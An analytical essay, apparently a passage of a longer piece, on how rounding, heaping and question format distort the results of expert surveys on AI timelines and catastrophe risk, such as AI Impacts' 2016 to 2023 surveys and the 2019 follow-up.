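The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points between 2022 and 2023, the largest change in any mean, but its median did not change. The mean for "on balance bad" rose by one point, while its median rose from 10% to 15%. A reader who saw only these medians would think researchers had become slightly more worried, but the combined mean for the two outcomes fell from 31% to 27%.

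In 2022 the median estimate of the risk was 5%, but 48% of the 559 respondents answered 10% or higher, and about a dozen more such answers would have raised the median to 10%. Headlines would then have reported that AI researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled since 2016, and a year later that it had halved. In 2023 the median was much further from changing, since that would have taken more than 300 additional answers of 10% or higher.

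The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave it at least a 50% chance tripled, from 3% to 9%. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% to 10%. Even a modest change in views could have halved that median if most respondents near it were answering 10%, 15% or 20%.

Medians on other questions have changed just as little. In each of the three surveys, the median chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years. So much happened in AI between 2016 and 2023 that it would be surprising if researchers' views on this had not changed at all.

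### When several medians agree

The similar answers to AI Impacts' different risk questions are weaker evidence of a robust result than they appear to be. AI Impacts treats the similarity as evidence of robustness, and its FAQ lists eight medians from the three surveys, all either 5% or 10%. If hardly anyone answers between 5% and 10%, a median in that region will almost always be one or the other, whatever the underlying beliefs are. The means for the four risk questions in 2023 were 9%, 14.4%, 16.2% and 19.4%, so the highest was more than double the lowest, even though three of the four medians were identical.

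AI Impacts has better support for its main conclusion, that the median researcher puts at least a 5% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. Heaping barely weakens this conclusion as long as we read "at least 5%" as "roughly 5% or more".

Heaping can also make groups look more different than they are. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, the median was 5% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment and 10% for a version that specified human inability to control AI. The second median is twice the first, but the shares of each group that answered 10% or more were close, at 47% and 51%. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

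The same caution applies to comparisons between groups of researchers. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for both the North American and European groups. This could reflect a large difference of opinion, or a small one that shifted the median between two round numbers where answers cluster.

Grace and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared researchers by seniority, because they reported the share of each group that gave at least 5% to "extremely bad": 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. They reasonably concluded that seniority made little difference. If they had reported medians, the figure for the most senior group would have been below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%, and somebody would probably have concluded that the most senior researchers were less worried.

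### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

In the invented survey, 45 of the 100 people gave *at least* a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 25 gave *more than* 10%, because 20 people answered exactly 10%. If beliefs were spread smoothly and people reported them exactly, the two counts would be almost equal.

This matters for one of the most quoted results of the 2023 survey, that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace and colleagues write "at least" in the abstract of their journal paper, but in the section on extinction they write that between 41% and 51% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10% chance". The press picked up the second version. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that roughly half of respondents saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

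The published medians show that "at least 10%" is the correct version. The 51% comes from the question about human inability to control AI, which had a median of 10%. If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%, so the 51% must include people who answered exactly 10%. A chart caption in the paper's appendix also has "10% or higher".

The same check turns up a more serious problem elsewhere in the appendix. In one table, 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put more than 10% on "extremely bad". Another gives a median of 5% for the people who had thought more about the issue. If these are the same people, the two figures can't both be right, and it would be unwise to quote the 71% until AI Impacts has explained it.

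We don't know how far the published shares would fall if the claim were "more than 10%", because Grace and colleagues don't report how many people answered exactly 10%. However, VentureBeat quotes the researchers as saying that a tenth of those surveyed gave extinction-level outcomes a chance of 25% or more. If this refers to the question on long-run outcomes, then 38% of respondents answered 10% or more and about 10% answered 25% or more. That leaves about 28% who answered at least 10% but less than 25%, a range in which the obvious round numbers are 10, 15 and 20. If half of them answered exactly 10% (which is only a guess), then about 24% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance, which sounds a good deal less alarming than 38%.

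Choosing the right phrase solves only part of the problem, because an answer of 10% could stand for anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, or from 5% to 15%, depending on how the person rounds. "At least 10%" counts everyone who answered 10%, including those who really believe the risk is 8%, while "more than 10%" excludes them all, including those who really believe it is 12%. In the invented survey, between 25 and 45 people could believe the risk is 10% or higher. In the real survey, 38% to 51% answered 10% or more, but the share who believe the risk is that high could be quite a bit lower.

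A similar problem affects the claim that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to an "extremely bad" outcome. But the median was 5%, so no more than half can have answered above 5%, and the claim would be false if it said "more than" instead of "at least".

### Confidence intervals for a median

Researchers often report a median with a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to show how much the result might have varied if the survey had happened to reach different people. For a large sample with smoothly spread answers, the width of this range depends on the standard error of the median, which is approximately:

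> standard error = 1 ÷ (2 × *f* × √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of answers and *f* is their density at the median, or how tightly they are packed there. Tighter packing gives a smaller error, because moving a few places up or down the ordered list barely changes the answer. In a heap all the answers are the same number, so the formula gives an error close to zero, even though the people who gave that number may have had quite different beliefs.

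In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which presented the results of the XPT, one reader thought the confidence intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, since the upper ends were only two to five times the lower ends. Another replied that the spread of the extreme answers doesn't affect a median's interval, and that the distribution was probably "pretty peaky" because forecasters round. Nobody in the discussion counted the answers to check, but the explanation is plausible.

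In the invented survey of 100 people, a standard method takes the 40th and 61st answers as the ends of the interval for the median, which gives a range of 5% to 10%. If 1,000 people had answered in the same proportions, the ends would be the 469th and 532nd answers, which both fall in the heap at 5%. That interval suggests that we know the median exactly. But if the people who answered 5% were rounding to the nearest 5, the median belief could be anywhere between 2.5% and 7.5%, and surveying more people in the same way wouldn't narrow that range.

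By this method, the upper end of the interval for "extremely bad" would have been at least 10% in 2022, because only 52% of the 559 respondents answered below 10%. In 2023, with 2,704 respondents and a smaller share answering 10% or above, both ends would almost certainly have been 5%. The 2023 interval means only that another sample of researchers would probably also have had a median answer of 5%, although it looks much more precise than the 2022 interval.

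In small groups, heaping can affect the ends of the interval around the median. The XPT's AI experts had a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10.00%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated this interval by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples at random from the existing answers and finding the median of each one. Each of these medians must be an answer that somebody gave or the midpoint between two answers. The upper end is probably exactly 10% because answers heaped at that number.

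Confidence intervals also don't measure how much the respondents disagree, although readers sometimes assume they do. The band that Grace and colleagues draw around their timeline curve is narrow because many people took the survey. Adamczewski found that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### Round numbers of years

The meaning of a round number of years, unlike that of a round percentage, depends on when the person gives it. Someone who answered "20 years" in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys would have been predicting 2036, then 2042, then 2043.

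Rounding can also make a fixed belief appear to drift. Suppose a researcher always believes that HLMI will arrive in 2043. The exact answers would be 27 years in 2016, 21 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Rounded to the nearest 5, they become 25, 20 and 20, which imply arrival in 2041, 2042 and 2043.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years away to about 37, and the published date hardly moved, going from 2061 to 2060. If most respondents had simply repeated the same round number of years, the forecast would have stayed at 45 years and the date would have moved one year later with each year that passed, to 2067.

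Then in 2023 the date dropped by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. The drop made headlines. Nearly all respondents give round numbers, so it is reasonable to ask whether rounding could have caused it.

Grace and colleagues tested the shift by comparing *trimmed means*, which are averages taken after dropping the highest and lowest answers. An ordinary mean would be useless because some respondents wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years in 2023, making the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL about 784,000 years. A trimmed mean ignores these answers, and because it averages answers at many different round numbers, it doesn't stay at one and then jump to the next as a median does. Among respondents who typed numbers of years for HLMI, the trimmed mean for the 50% point was 12.5 years lower in 2023 than in 2022 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

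Rounding is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. Someone who rounds to the nearest 10 changes their answer by at most 5 years. To get even a 10-year fall from rounding alone, everyone in 2022 would have had to round up by 5 years and everyone in 2023 round down by 5. But some people round up and others round down, so most of this cancels out across hundreds of respondents. The argument is weaker for people with very long timelines, since someone choosing between 50 and 100 years can be off by 25, but trimming removes many of the longest answers.

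The fixed-years group provides a separate check, because these respondents gave percentages and never had to round a number of years. Their 2023 forecast reached 50% at 34 years. In 2022, the forecast for both formats combined reached 50% at 37 years. The fixed-years format gave later dates than the other format that year too, so its own 2022 figure must have been above 37, and the group's forecast must have fallen by more than three years.

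Rounding down alone doesn't explain the shift in 2023, because it should have lowered answers about other milestones as well. The trimmed mean for AI researchers fell by 22 years, but the one for truck drivers didn't fall (it rose by an estimated tenth of a year or so). The wider range of conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the shift either, since authors from the two original conferences and the four new ones differed by only about three months on HLMI.

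The shift towards earlier dates is therefore real, but its size is less certain than "13 years" suggests. The trimmed means count years from the date of each survey, and the 2023 survey was more than a year after the 2022 one, so a fall of 12.5 years in the typed answers moves the predicted date only about 11 years earlier. The confidence interval is about ten years wide, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "roughly a decade earlier".

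The change in the FAOL forecast calls for more caution. The published date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, while the trimmed mean fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62. At this range, respondents type numbers like 70, 100 and 200, so someone who comes to expect FAOL only slightly sooner may cut their answer by 50 or 100 years, or not change it at all. Researchers probably did expect full automation sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but it would be unwise to rely on the 48-year figure.

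## Asking for a probability by a date, or a date for a probability

The published date for HLMI moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Within the 2023 survey, two groups of researchers gave dates 17 years apart for the same question, and the only planned difference between the groups was the answer format.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent, with equal chances, to either the fixed-years format, which asks for percentages, or the fixed-probabilities format, which asks for numbers of years. AI Impacts kept each person in one format to reduce confusion.

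Nobody answered in both formats, so we can compare the two groups but can't check whether any one researcher's answers were consistent. Grace and colleagues discarded some unusable answers after the random split, which could have unbalanced the groups. The HLMI question still had 837 people in the fixed-years format and 875 in the fixed-probabilities format, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

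### Why the two formats should agree

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability a researcher gives to HLMI arriving within *t* years. The two formats ask for different points on this one curve:

> Fixed years: the values of *F*(10), *F*(20) and *F*(40)
>
> Fixed probabilities: the values of *t* at which *F*(*t*) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of HLMI grows by 2.5 percentage points a year until it reaches 100% after 40 years. In the fixed-years format, this person should answer 25% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years and 100% for 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, the same person should answer 4 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 36 years for 90%, which all lie on the same line as the first three answers.

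The medians of two random groups should fit together in the same way. If at least half of all researchers reach a 50% chance within 20 years, then at least half should answer 50% or more when asked about 20 years, so the median answer to that question should be 50% or higher. The same rule applies to shares other than half. If 85% of one group reach a 50% chance within 20 years, then 85% of the other group should give at least 50% for 20 years. Chance will make the match slightly inexact, but checking it requires no curve fitting or averaging.

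### The gap in each survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the two formats as "logically equivalent" apart from the points they sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, but the format affected the answers to every prediction question in their 2016 survey, as it had in pilot studies. The fixed-years format gave later dates.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They used an easier definition, which requires machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They reported that the 139 people in the fixed-probabilities format gave timelines "57% shorter" than the 150 in the fixed-years format. That figure appears to be a mistake. Their regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format is −0.570.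 Since *e* to the power of −0.570 is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. The standard error implies a range from about 17% to 61% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing this result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested. That correction is probably too strict here, because the 2016 survey had already found the effect and the researchers were testing a specific prediction.

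They also recontacted people who had taken the 2016 survey, 49 of whom answered the HLMI question again with the same definition and format as before.

| Question | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (27 people) | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance (27 people) | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance (27 people) | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (22 people) | 2% | 1% |
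| Chance within 20 years (22 people) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years (22 people) | 22% | 10% |

In 2019, the median person in the first group said the probability of HLMI would reach 50% in 40 years, while the median person in the second group gave a probability of 10% within 40 years. The groups are tiny, so chance could explain part of the difference, but the difference is very large.

The 2016 medians are 17, 47 and 97 years. With 27 answers, each median is an answer that somebody gave, but people rarely type numbers like these. Each is three short of a round number, so the respondents probably typed 20, 50 and 100, and Zhang and colleagues probably counted them from 2019 instead of 2016.

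The format even affected whether these researchers seemed to have changed their minds. Those who gave percentages had become more sceptical by 2019 (*p* = 0.03), while those who gave years showed no detectable change (*p* = 0.86). With so few people, the difference could easily be a fluke.

In 2022 the fixed-years format again gave later dates, but Grace and colleagues don't give separate figures for that year. In 2023 the 50% point was 34 years away for the fixed-years group and 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group. The published date of 2047 weights the two formats equally because they didn't know which was more accurate.

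### The gap in the raw answers

Both 2023 figures come from fitted curves, so we should check that the fitting didn't create the difference. By the rule above, the raw fixed-probabilities medians from Adamczewski (5, 20 and 50 years) limit which median answers in the fixed-years format would be consistent with them.

| HLMI within | Range consistent with the fixed-probabilities medians | Actual fixed-years median |
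|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% to 50% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% to 90% | 30% |
| 40 years | 50% to 90% | 50% |

The two groups' answers contradict each other only at 20 years. The first group gave 20 years as the date for a 50% chance, while the second gave a 30% chance at 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. The second group's answers for 10 and 40 years are consistent with the first group's, but both are at the very bottom of the range that the first group's answers allow.

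The fitted curves agree quite well with these raw answers, so the gap between the two groups did not come from the curve fitting. The fixed-years group's *average* probabilities were 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%, and a straight line between the last two crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the fitted 34. The fixed-probabilities group's median of 20 years is close to the fitted 17.

The gap between the formats also appears among people whose views are far from the middle. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years. In the fixed-years format, the share giving at least a 10% chance didn't reach 85% until the question asked about 40 years. The gap is smaller among the people who expect HLMI soonest. About 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance within 7 years, and about 15% of the fixed-years group gave at least a 50% chance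 for 10 years.

The job of retail salesperson is an even clearer example. Adamczewski points out that about half of the fixed-years respondents thought machines were at least 50% likely to be able to do the job by 2043, compared with about 85% of the fixed-probabilities respondents. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 90% chance by 2073, while well over 85% of the fixed-probabilities respondents put the date for a 90% chance earlier than that.

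The gap is harder to measure for FAOL. The fixed-probabilities group put a 10% chance at 40 years and the fixed-years group at 50, a fairly small difference for an event this remote. We can't compare the 50% points directly, because the fixed-years question stopped at 50 years and the fixed-probabilities group's median was 70.

### What might cause the gap

Zhang and colleagues leave the cause of the gap to future research. Several explanations are plausible, but the published answers are enough to rule out some of them as the main cause.

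People who answer in years tend to choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, while people who answer in percentages tend to choose 10, 30 or 50. If we look only at the HLMI medians, this rounding could matter a good deal. A respondent who considers only 20 and 50 years, and picks the nearer one, would round a belief of 34 years down to 20 but a belief of 36 years up to 50. Across a long list of questions, rounding should therefore produce differences between the formats in both directions. The fixed-years format has consistently given later dates, so rounding probably changes the size of the gap on particular questions but doesn't cause it.

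Respondents who are unsure of a probability may drift towards 50%, the middle of the scale. This would make far-off dates look too unlikely and near dates look too likely. The retail salesperson answers fit the prediction for far-off dates, since the fixed-years group gave lower probabilities for 2043 and 2073 than the fixed-probabilities group's answers imply. The HLMI answers don't fit the prediction for near dates. The fixed-probabilities answers imply a chance between 10% and 50% at 10 years, so a drift towards 50% should have put the fixed-years median near the top of that range, but it was at the bottom. In the 2019 follow-up, people gave 10% where the fixed-probabilities format implied at least 50%, which is a move away from the middle.

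The evidence points against reluctance to write a very distant year as the explanation for the gap between the formats. Typing "300 years" may feel sillier than typing "5%" for a 50-year period, but if people in the fixed-probabilities format shortened their answers for this reason, the gap should be widest for remote events and almost vanish for near ones. Instead, it is large for retail salespeople, although about 85% of respondents put the 50% point within 20 years and had no need to write a distant date. It is modest for FAOL at the 10% level, where many people did need to. Respondents also typed 200, 500 and "never" for FAOL without much apparent embarrassment.

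Some people may have skipped the question instead. The most-skipped question in the 2023 survey was the fixed-probabilities version for AI researchers' own jobs, which nearly 10% of those who saw it left blank. Even if all of them had very long timelines, the true median would be only about five percentiles higher among the recorded answers. That could matter where answers are widely spread, but it is too small a shift to explain the retail salesperson answers, where the 85th percentile would have to become the median.

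The listed probabilities may anchor respondents. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that it will be 90% likely some day, and a respondent who has just read "50%" and "90%" may start to think of the event as likely and therefore fairly near. In the fixed-years format, the same respondent can express doubt by giving a low probability. If this anchoring makes dates earlier, asking about 1%, 10% and 30% instead should produce later dates at the 10% point, which both lists share. Nobody can check this with the existing data, because all of these surveys used 10%, 50% and 90%.

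Respondents may anchor on the dates listed in the question, taking them as a hint about the relevant timescale. In a list of 10, 20 and 50 years, 10 years is the nearest date, so a low probability may seem appropriate, while in a list of 1, 5 and 10 years it is the furthest, so a high one may. Changing the other dates in the list should therefore change the answer for 10 years.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys both asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, and 18 appeared in both. For these questions, the fixed-years format in the 2016 survey listed 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and colleagues replaced those dates with 1, 5 and 10 years, for reasons unrelated to testing the effect of the change. The median chance of reaching the milestone within 10 years rose for all 18.

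AI had made progress in the meantime, so a rise isn't surprising in itself. But the fixed-probabilities format, whose wording listed the same three probabilities both times, gives us something to compare it with. There, the median number of years until a 50% chance fell for 11 milestones, stayed the same for one and *rose* for six. For those six, the two formats moved in opposite directions:

| Milestone | Chance within 10 years, 2016 | Chance within 10 years, 2019 | Years until a 50% chance, 2016 | Years until a 50% chance, 2019 |
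|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 55% | 80% | 5.5 | 10 |
| Run phone banking services | 40% | 90% | 6 | 8 |
| Write a history essay | 25% | 85% | 7 | 10 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 25% | 60% | 8 | 10 |
| Group unseen objects | 50% | 98% | 4.5 | 5 |
| Work out a virtual world's equations | 20% | 40% | 10 | 12.5 |

The usual gap also mostly disappeared in 2019. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities median reached a 50% chance within 10 years for 15 of the 18 milestones, so the fixed-years group should have given at least 50% at 10 years for all 15. It gave between 20% and 40% for six of them. In 2019, the fixed-probabilities median reached 50% within 10 years for 14 milestones, and the fixed-years group gave at least 50% at 10 years for all 14. The gap reversed for history essays and laundry, where the fixed-years group reached 50% at 5 years and the fixed-probabilities group at 10.

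This is the best evidence available on the cause, though it falls short of an experiment. The two surveys were three years apart and had different respondents, and each figure in the table comes from between 10 and 29 people. Some descriptions also changed, such as the history essay, which was for high school in 2016 and for college in 2019. The 2016 survey asked when a milestone would be "feasible", while the 2019 survey asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public. This harder standard should have lowered the 10-year probabilities, but they rose. The wording changes also applied to both formats, so they don't easily explain why answers to the two formats diverged.

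If the listed dates do have this effect, one of the 2019 survey's main findings needs a caveat. Zhang and colleagues report that the combined forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones moved earlier. They argue that because the 2019 standard was harder, an earlier forecast means "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed". They don't allow for the new list of dates, which could have moved half the answers earlier without any change in belief.

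The listed dates probably don't explain the whole gap between the two formats. The HLMI question listed 10, 20 and 40 years, and the fixed-probabilities group's median was 20, the middle date. A pull towards the listed dates gives no obvious reason for the fixed-years group to end up at twice that. For FAOL, the listed dates all come before the fixed-probabilities group's answer of 70 years, so they should pull the fixed-years group's answers earlier. That would partly cancel whatever else makes the fixed-years format produce later dates, and may be why the FAOL gap is small at the 10% level. The listed probabilities are the obvious candidate for the rest of the gap, mainly because nobody has tested them yet.

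### 40 years or 50

The fixed-years question about HLMI ended at 40 years, while the questions about FAOL, occupations and narrower tasks ended at 50. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that this was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept so that the results would remain comparable. (The 2017 paper adds to the confusion by giving the dates as 10, 25 and 50 years, which doesn't match the 2016 data that Zhang and colleagues analysed.)

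This can't be used to test anchoring on dates, because no random group in the AI Impacts surveys answered the HLMI question with 50 years in place of 40. Any comparison has to be between HLMI and some other event, and respondents had other reasons to answer those questions differently. For instance, the FAOL question came after several questions about particular jobs, and only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

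The 2019 survey came closer to isolating the effect of the dates. New respondents were asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and people from the 2016 survey about 10, 20 and 40. But the new respondents also had the easier definition of HLMI, so we still can't separate the effect of the dates from that of the definition. A proper test would give two random groups the same definition but different final dates, then compare their answers for the dates they share, 10 and 20 years.

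We can at least rule out the mistake as the cause of the large gap between HLMI and FAOL. People in the fixed-probabilities format saw no listed dates, and their medians for a 50% chance were still 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Some respondents gave probabilities that fell as the date got later, which is inconsistent. In 2023, Grace and colleagues threw out 555 such answers from 206 people, about 3% of the answers to the timing questions and 7% of the people who saw them. In 2022, they threw out 92 from 38 people, about 2% of answers and 5% of people. Zhang and colleagues dropped 12 respondents for the same reason in 2019.

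People could make this mistake in either format. In the fixed-probabilities format, for example, someone could write 30 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues don't report how many of the discarded answers came from each format.

A likely cause in the fixed-years format is that people read the question as asking about separate periods. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI in the first 10 years, a 30% chance in the following 10 and a 20% chance after that. The correct answers for 10 and 20 years are 50% and 80%, but this researcher might type 50, 30 and 20, which add up to 100.

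Grace and colleagues looked for this and discarded another 117 answers, from 67 people whose three probabilities added up to 100 and who had also given falling probabilities on a different question. (A later passage in the same appendix puts the two exclusions at 196 and 7 people, not 206 and 67, without explanation.) Requiring both signs was sensible, because a careful respondent can honestly answer 10, 30 and 60.

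However, this filter catches the mistake more often in early forecasts than in late ones. The researcher who typed 50, 30 and 20 expects HLMI soon, and the filter removes that answer because the numbers fall. Another researcher might make the same mistake with 20, 30 and 50, meaning a 20% chance in the first period, 30% in the second and 50% in the third. Those numbers rise, so the answer stays in the data unless the person makes a mistake elsewhere. The analyst then reads it as a 50% chance by the last date, when the researcher meant 100%. Both the missing early forecasts and the misread late ones make the fixed-years group appear to expect HLMI later than it does.

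The effect is probably too small to explain the gap. Suppose that one in ten of the remaining fixed-years respondents typed 20, 30 and 50 when they meant 20, 50 and 100. Correcting their answers would raise the group's average by 2 points at 20 years and 5 points at 40 years. The average would then cross 50% at about 32 years instead of 35, still far later than the 17 years in the other format. Anyone could test this in the anonymised data by counting how many of the remaining answers add up to exactly 100 and checking whether the same people's answers to other questions do too.

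## Which timing format gives better forecasts

AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. If one were clearly better, we could drop the other, and the survey's date for HLMI would be about 2040 or 2057, depending on which we kept, instead of 2047. We can't score the HLMI answers until HLMI arrives, but we can check how accurate each format is on questions with known answers and how well researchers predicted narrower AI milestones.

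### Telling good forecasters from bad ones

Psychologists usually call the fixed-probabilities format the *quantile* format. In the *probability* format, people are given values and say how likely they are, as they do with dates in the fixed-years format. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, with 1,147 people recruited online. One question was about the closing value of the US dollar against the Russian ruble on May 31, 2024. In the quantile format, people gave the five values that they thought the exchange rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more".

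In the first survey, each person answered two sets of six questions, one set in each format. In the fifth survey they answered the same two sets with the formats swapped, so a person's two quantile scores came from different questions. Those two scores correlated at .58. The two probability scores correlated at only .26, so a person's accuracy with that format in the first survey only weakly predicted their accuracy with it in the fifth.

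Zhu and colleagues also used people's scores in the second, third and fourth surveys to predict their scores in the first and fifth. These scores explained 66% of the variation between people in the quantile format and 17% in the probability format. The size of the quantile format's advantage depended on the questions, though. Cronbach's alpha runs from about 0 to 1 and is higher when people who do well on one question also do well on the others. For one set of questions in the first survey, it was .66 in the quantile format and .06 in the probability format, but for another set it was .60 and .50.

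These results show how reliably a format ranks people, but a reliable format can still be biased. If the quantile format made everyone's dates five years too early, the people who did worst in the first survey would mostly still do worst in the fifth, so the correlation could be high despite the bias.

Some of the quantile format's reliability may come from confusion. Zhu and colleagues found quantile answers that made no sense, such as values that fell as the percentages rose, or that rose and then fell as if the person were drawing a bell curve. The preprint version of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that errors and signs of misunderstanding were more common in the quantile format. Someone who makes the same mistake in both surveys gets two bad scores, which raises the correlation between the surveys. If the scoring included such answers, the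 quantile format partly measured who had understood the question.

The scoring rules probably account for some of the difference too. Zhu and colleagues graded quantile answers with the S-score, which *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes as based on the distance between each of the person's values and the outcome. An answer that misses by 20 rubles scores worse than one that misses by 2. The score for the probability format depends only on which range the outcome fell in. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that the probability scores differed little when the outcome was close to what people expected. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities on the right range by luck could get a perfect score.

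The same would be true of AI milestones. If a milestone arrives in 2026, the fixed-probabilities format immediately shows that a researcher who put the 50% point at 2030 did better than one who put it at 2060. The fixed-years format gives a yes or no for each listed date, so telling the two researchers apart would take many more milestones.

AI Impacts averages everyone's curves rather than picking out the best forecasters. Each format had more than 800 respondents for HLMI, so averaging cancels out most of the random error in individual answers. It doesn't remove error that everyone shares, as Han and Budescu (2019) point out in *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators*. To choose between 17 years and 34 years, we need to know which format has less shared error, and Zhu and colleagues' correlations don't measure that.

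### Ranges that are too narrow

Older research on overconfidence instead favors asking for probabilities over ranges. When people give ranges they are 90% sure of, about 90% of those ranges should contain the true value, but far fewer do. Han and Budescu report that Klayman and colleagues (1999) found overconfidence of 45 percentage points for such ranges, meaning only about 45% contained the true value. When people gave a probability instead, overconfidence was only 5 points. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) also found worse calibration for ranges.

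The fixed-probabilities format asks researchers for the dates by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI, which amounts to asking for an 80% range. If that range is too narrow, the 10% date is too late and the 90% date is too early, but the date for a 50% chance could still be right. So even if this research applies fully to AI researchers, it gives no reason to prefer 34 years to 17.

The narrow-range explanation also doesn't fit the HLMI answers very well. If the fixed-probabilities format only made ranges too narrow, its 10% dates should be later than the other format's, but they are earlier. The median respondent in that format put a 10% chance 5 years away, while the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave 10% for 10 years. The whole range is shifted towards the present, which narrowing alone can't explain.

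Ranges aren't always much too narrow. Budescu and Du (2007) showed 63 graduate accounting students a year of prices for 40 real but unnamed stocks. The students gave 50%, 70% and 90% ranges for each stock's price three months later, and the probability that the price would be above $20. Overall, the ranges were no worse calibrated than the probabilities. The 50% ranges were too wide, the 70% ranges were about right and the 90% ranges were too narrow.

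The disagreement may be partly because Budescu and Du's students gave several ranges for the same stock. According to two studies that Han and Budescu discuss, people who give just one range tend to make it about equally wide whether the question asks for 50% or 80%. People who give several can compare them, and will usually notice that the 90% range should be wider than the 50% one. The AI surveys ask for three dates together, which is closer to Budescu and Du's design. If Budescu and Du's results carry over, an 80% range for HLMI would be only somewhat too narrow.

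### Direct comparisons of accuracy

Few experiments have directly compared the accuracy of the two formats, and their results conflict. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reviews several and finds neither format clearly better. In *bisection*, a version of the quantile format, the forecaster names a value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way. Murphy and Winkler found that these forecasts matched the observed frequencies much more closely than probabilities for fixed intervals did. A later comparison with 345 historical data points found the opposite.

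A format that gave clearly better forecasts on such questions might still not be the better one for HLMI. Anyone forecasting the ruble can look up today's exchange rate and how much it usually moves in a few months. HLMI has no current value to start from, and a researcher who thinks it may never arrive has no sensible date to give for a 90% chance.

The numbers printed in the question may also help people forecast the ruble rate but hurt their forecasts of AI timelines. Whoever wrote the ruble ranges presumably knew roughly where the rate was, so a respondent who had no idea could learn something from seeing "less than 80" at one end and "95 or more" at the other. AI Impacts had no such knowledge when it chose 10, 20 and 40 years, so those numbers could mislead respondents who treat them as a hint.

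Zhu and colleagues' probability format also differs from the fixed-years format. Theirs asked for the chance that the answer fell in each separate range, while the fixed-years format asks for the chance that HLMI has arrived *by* each date, and some AI researchers seem to have misread that question. The fixed-years format could therefore do worse in an AI survey than the probability format did in these experiments. AI researchers also probably understand percentiles better than most people recruited online, so they should give fewer nonsensical answers in the fixed-probabilities format.

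### A third estimate from the same researchers

Grace and colleagues also estimated when human-level AI would arrive without using either format. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered 20% of the distance in 5 years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the fixed-probabilities group's 17 than to the fixed-years group's 34.

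This is weak evidence that the earlier dates fit better with what researchers believe about their own work. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so it should arrive when the slowest necessary area gets there, which could be long after the median one and would favour the later date. But most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, which a projection at a constant pace ignores. We don't know which of these two errors is larger. Even if 19 years is exactly what researchers believe, they could be wrong.

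### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The AI Impacts surveys ask about dozens of narrower tasks, and enough time has passed to score some of the answers. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 tasks from that survey. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Because Levermore could see only what labs had published six and a half years after the survey, Levermore scored the forecasts at five and a half years.

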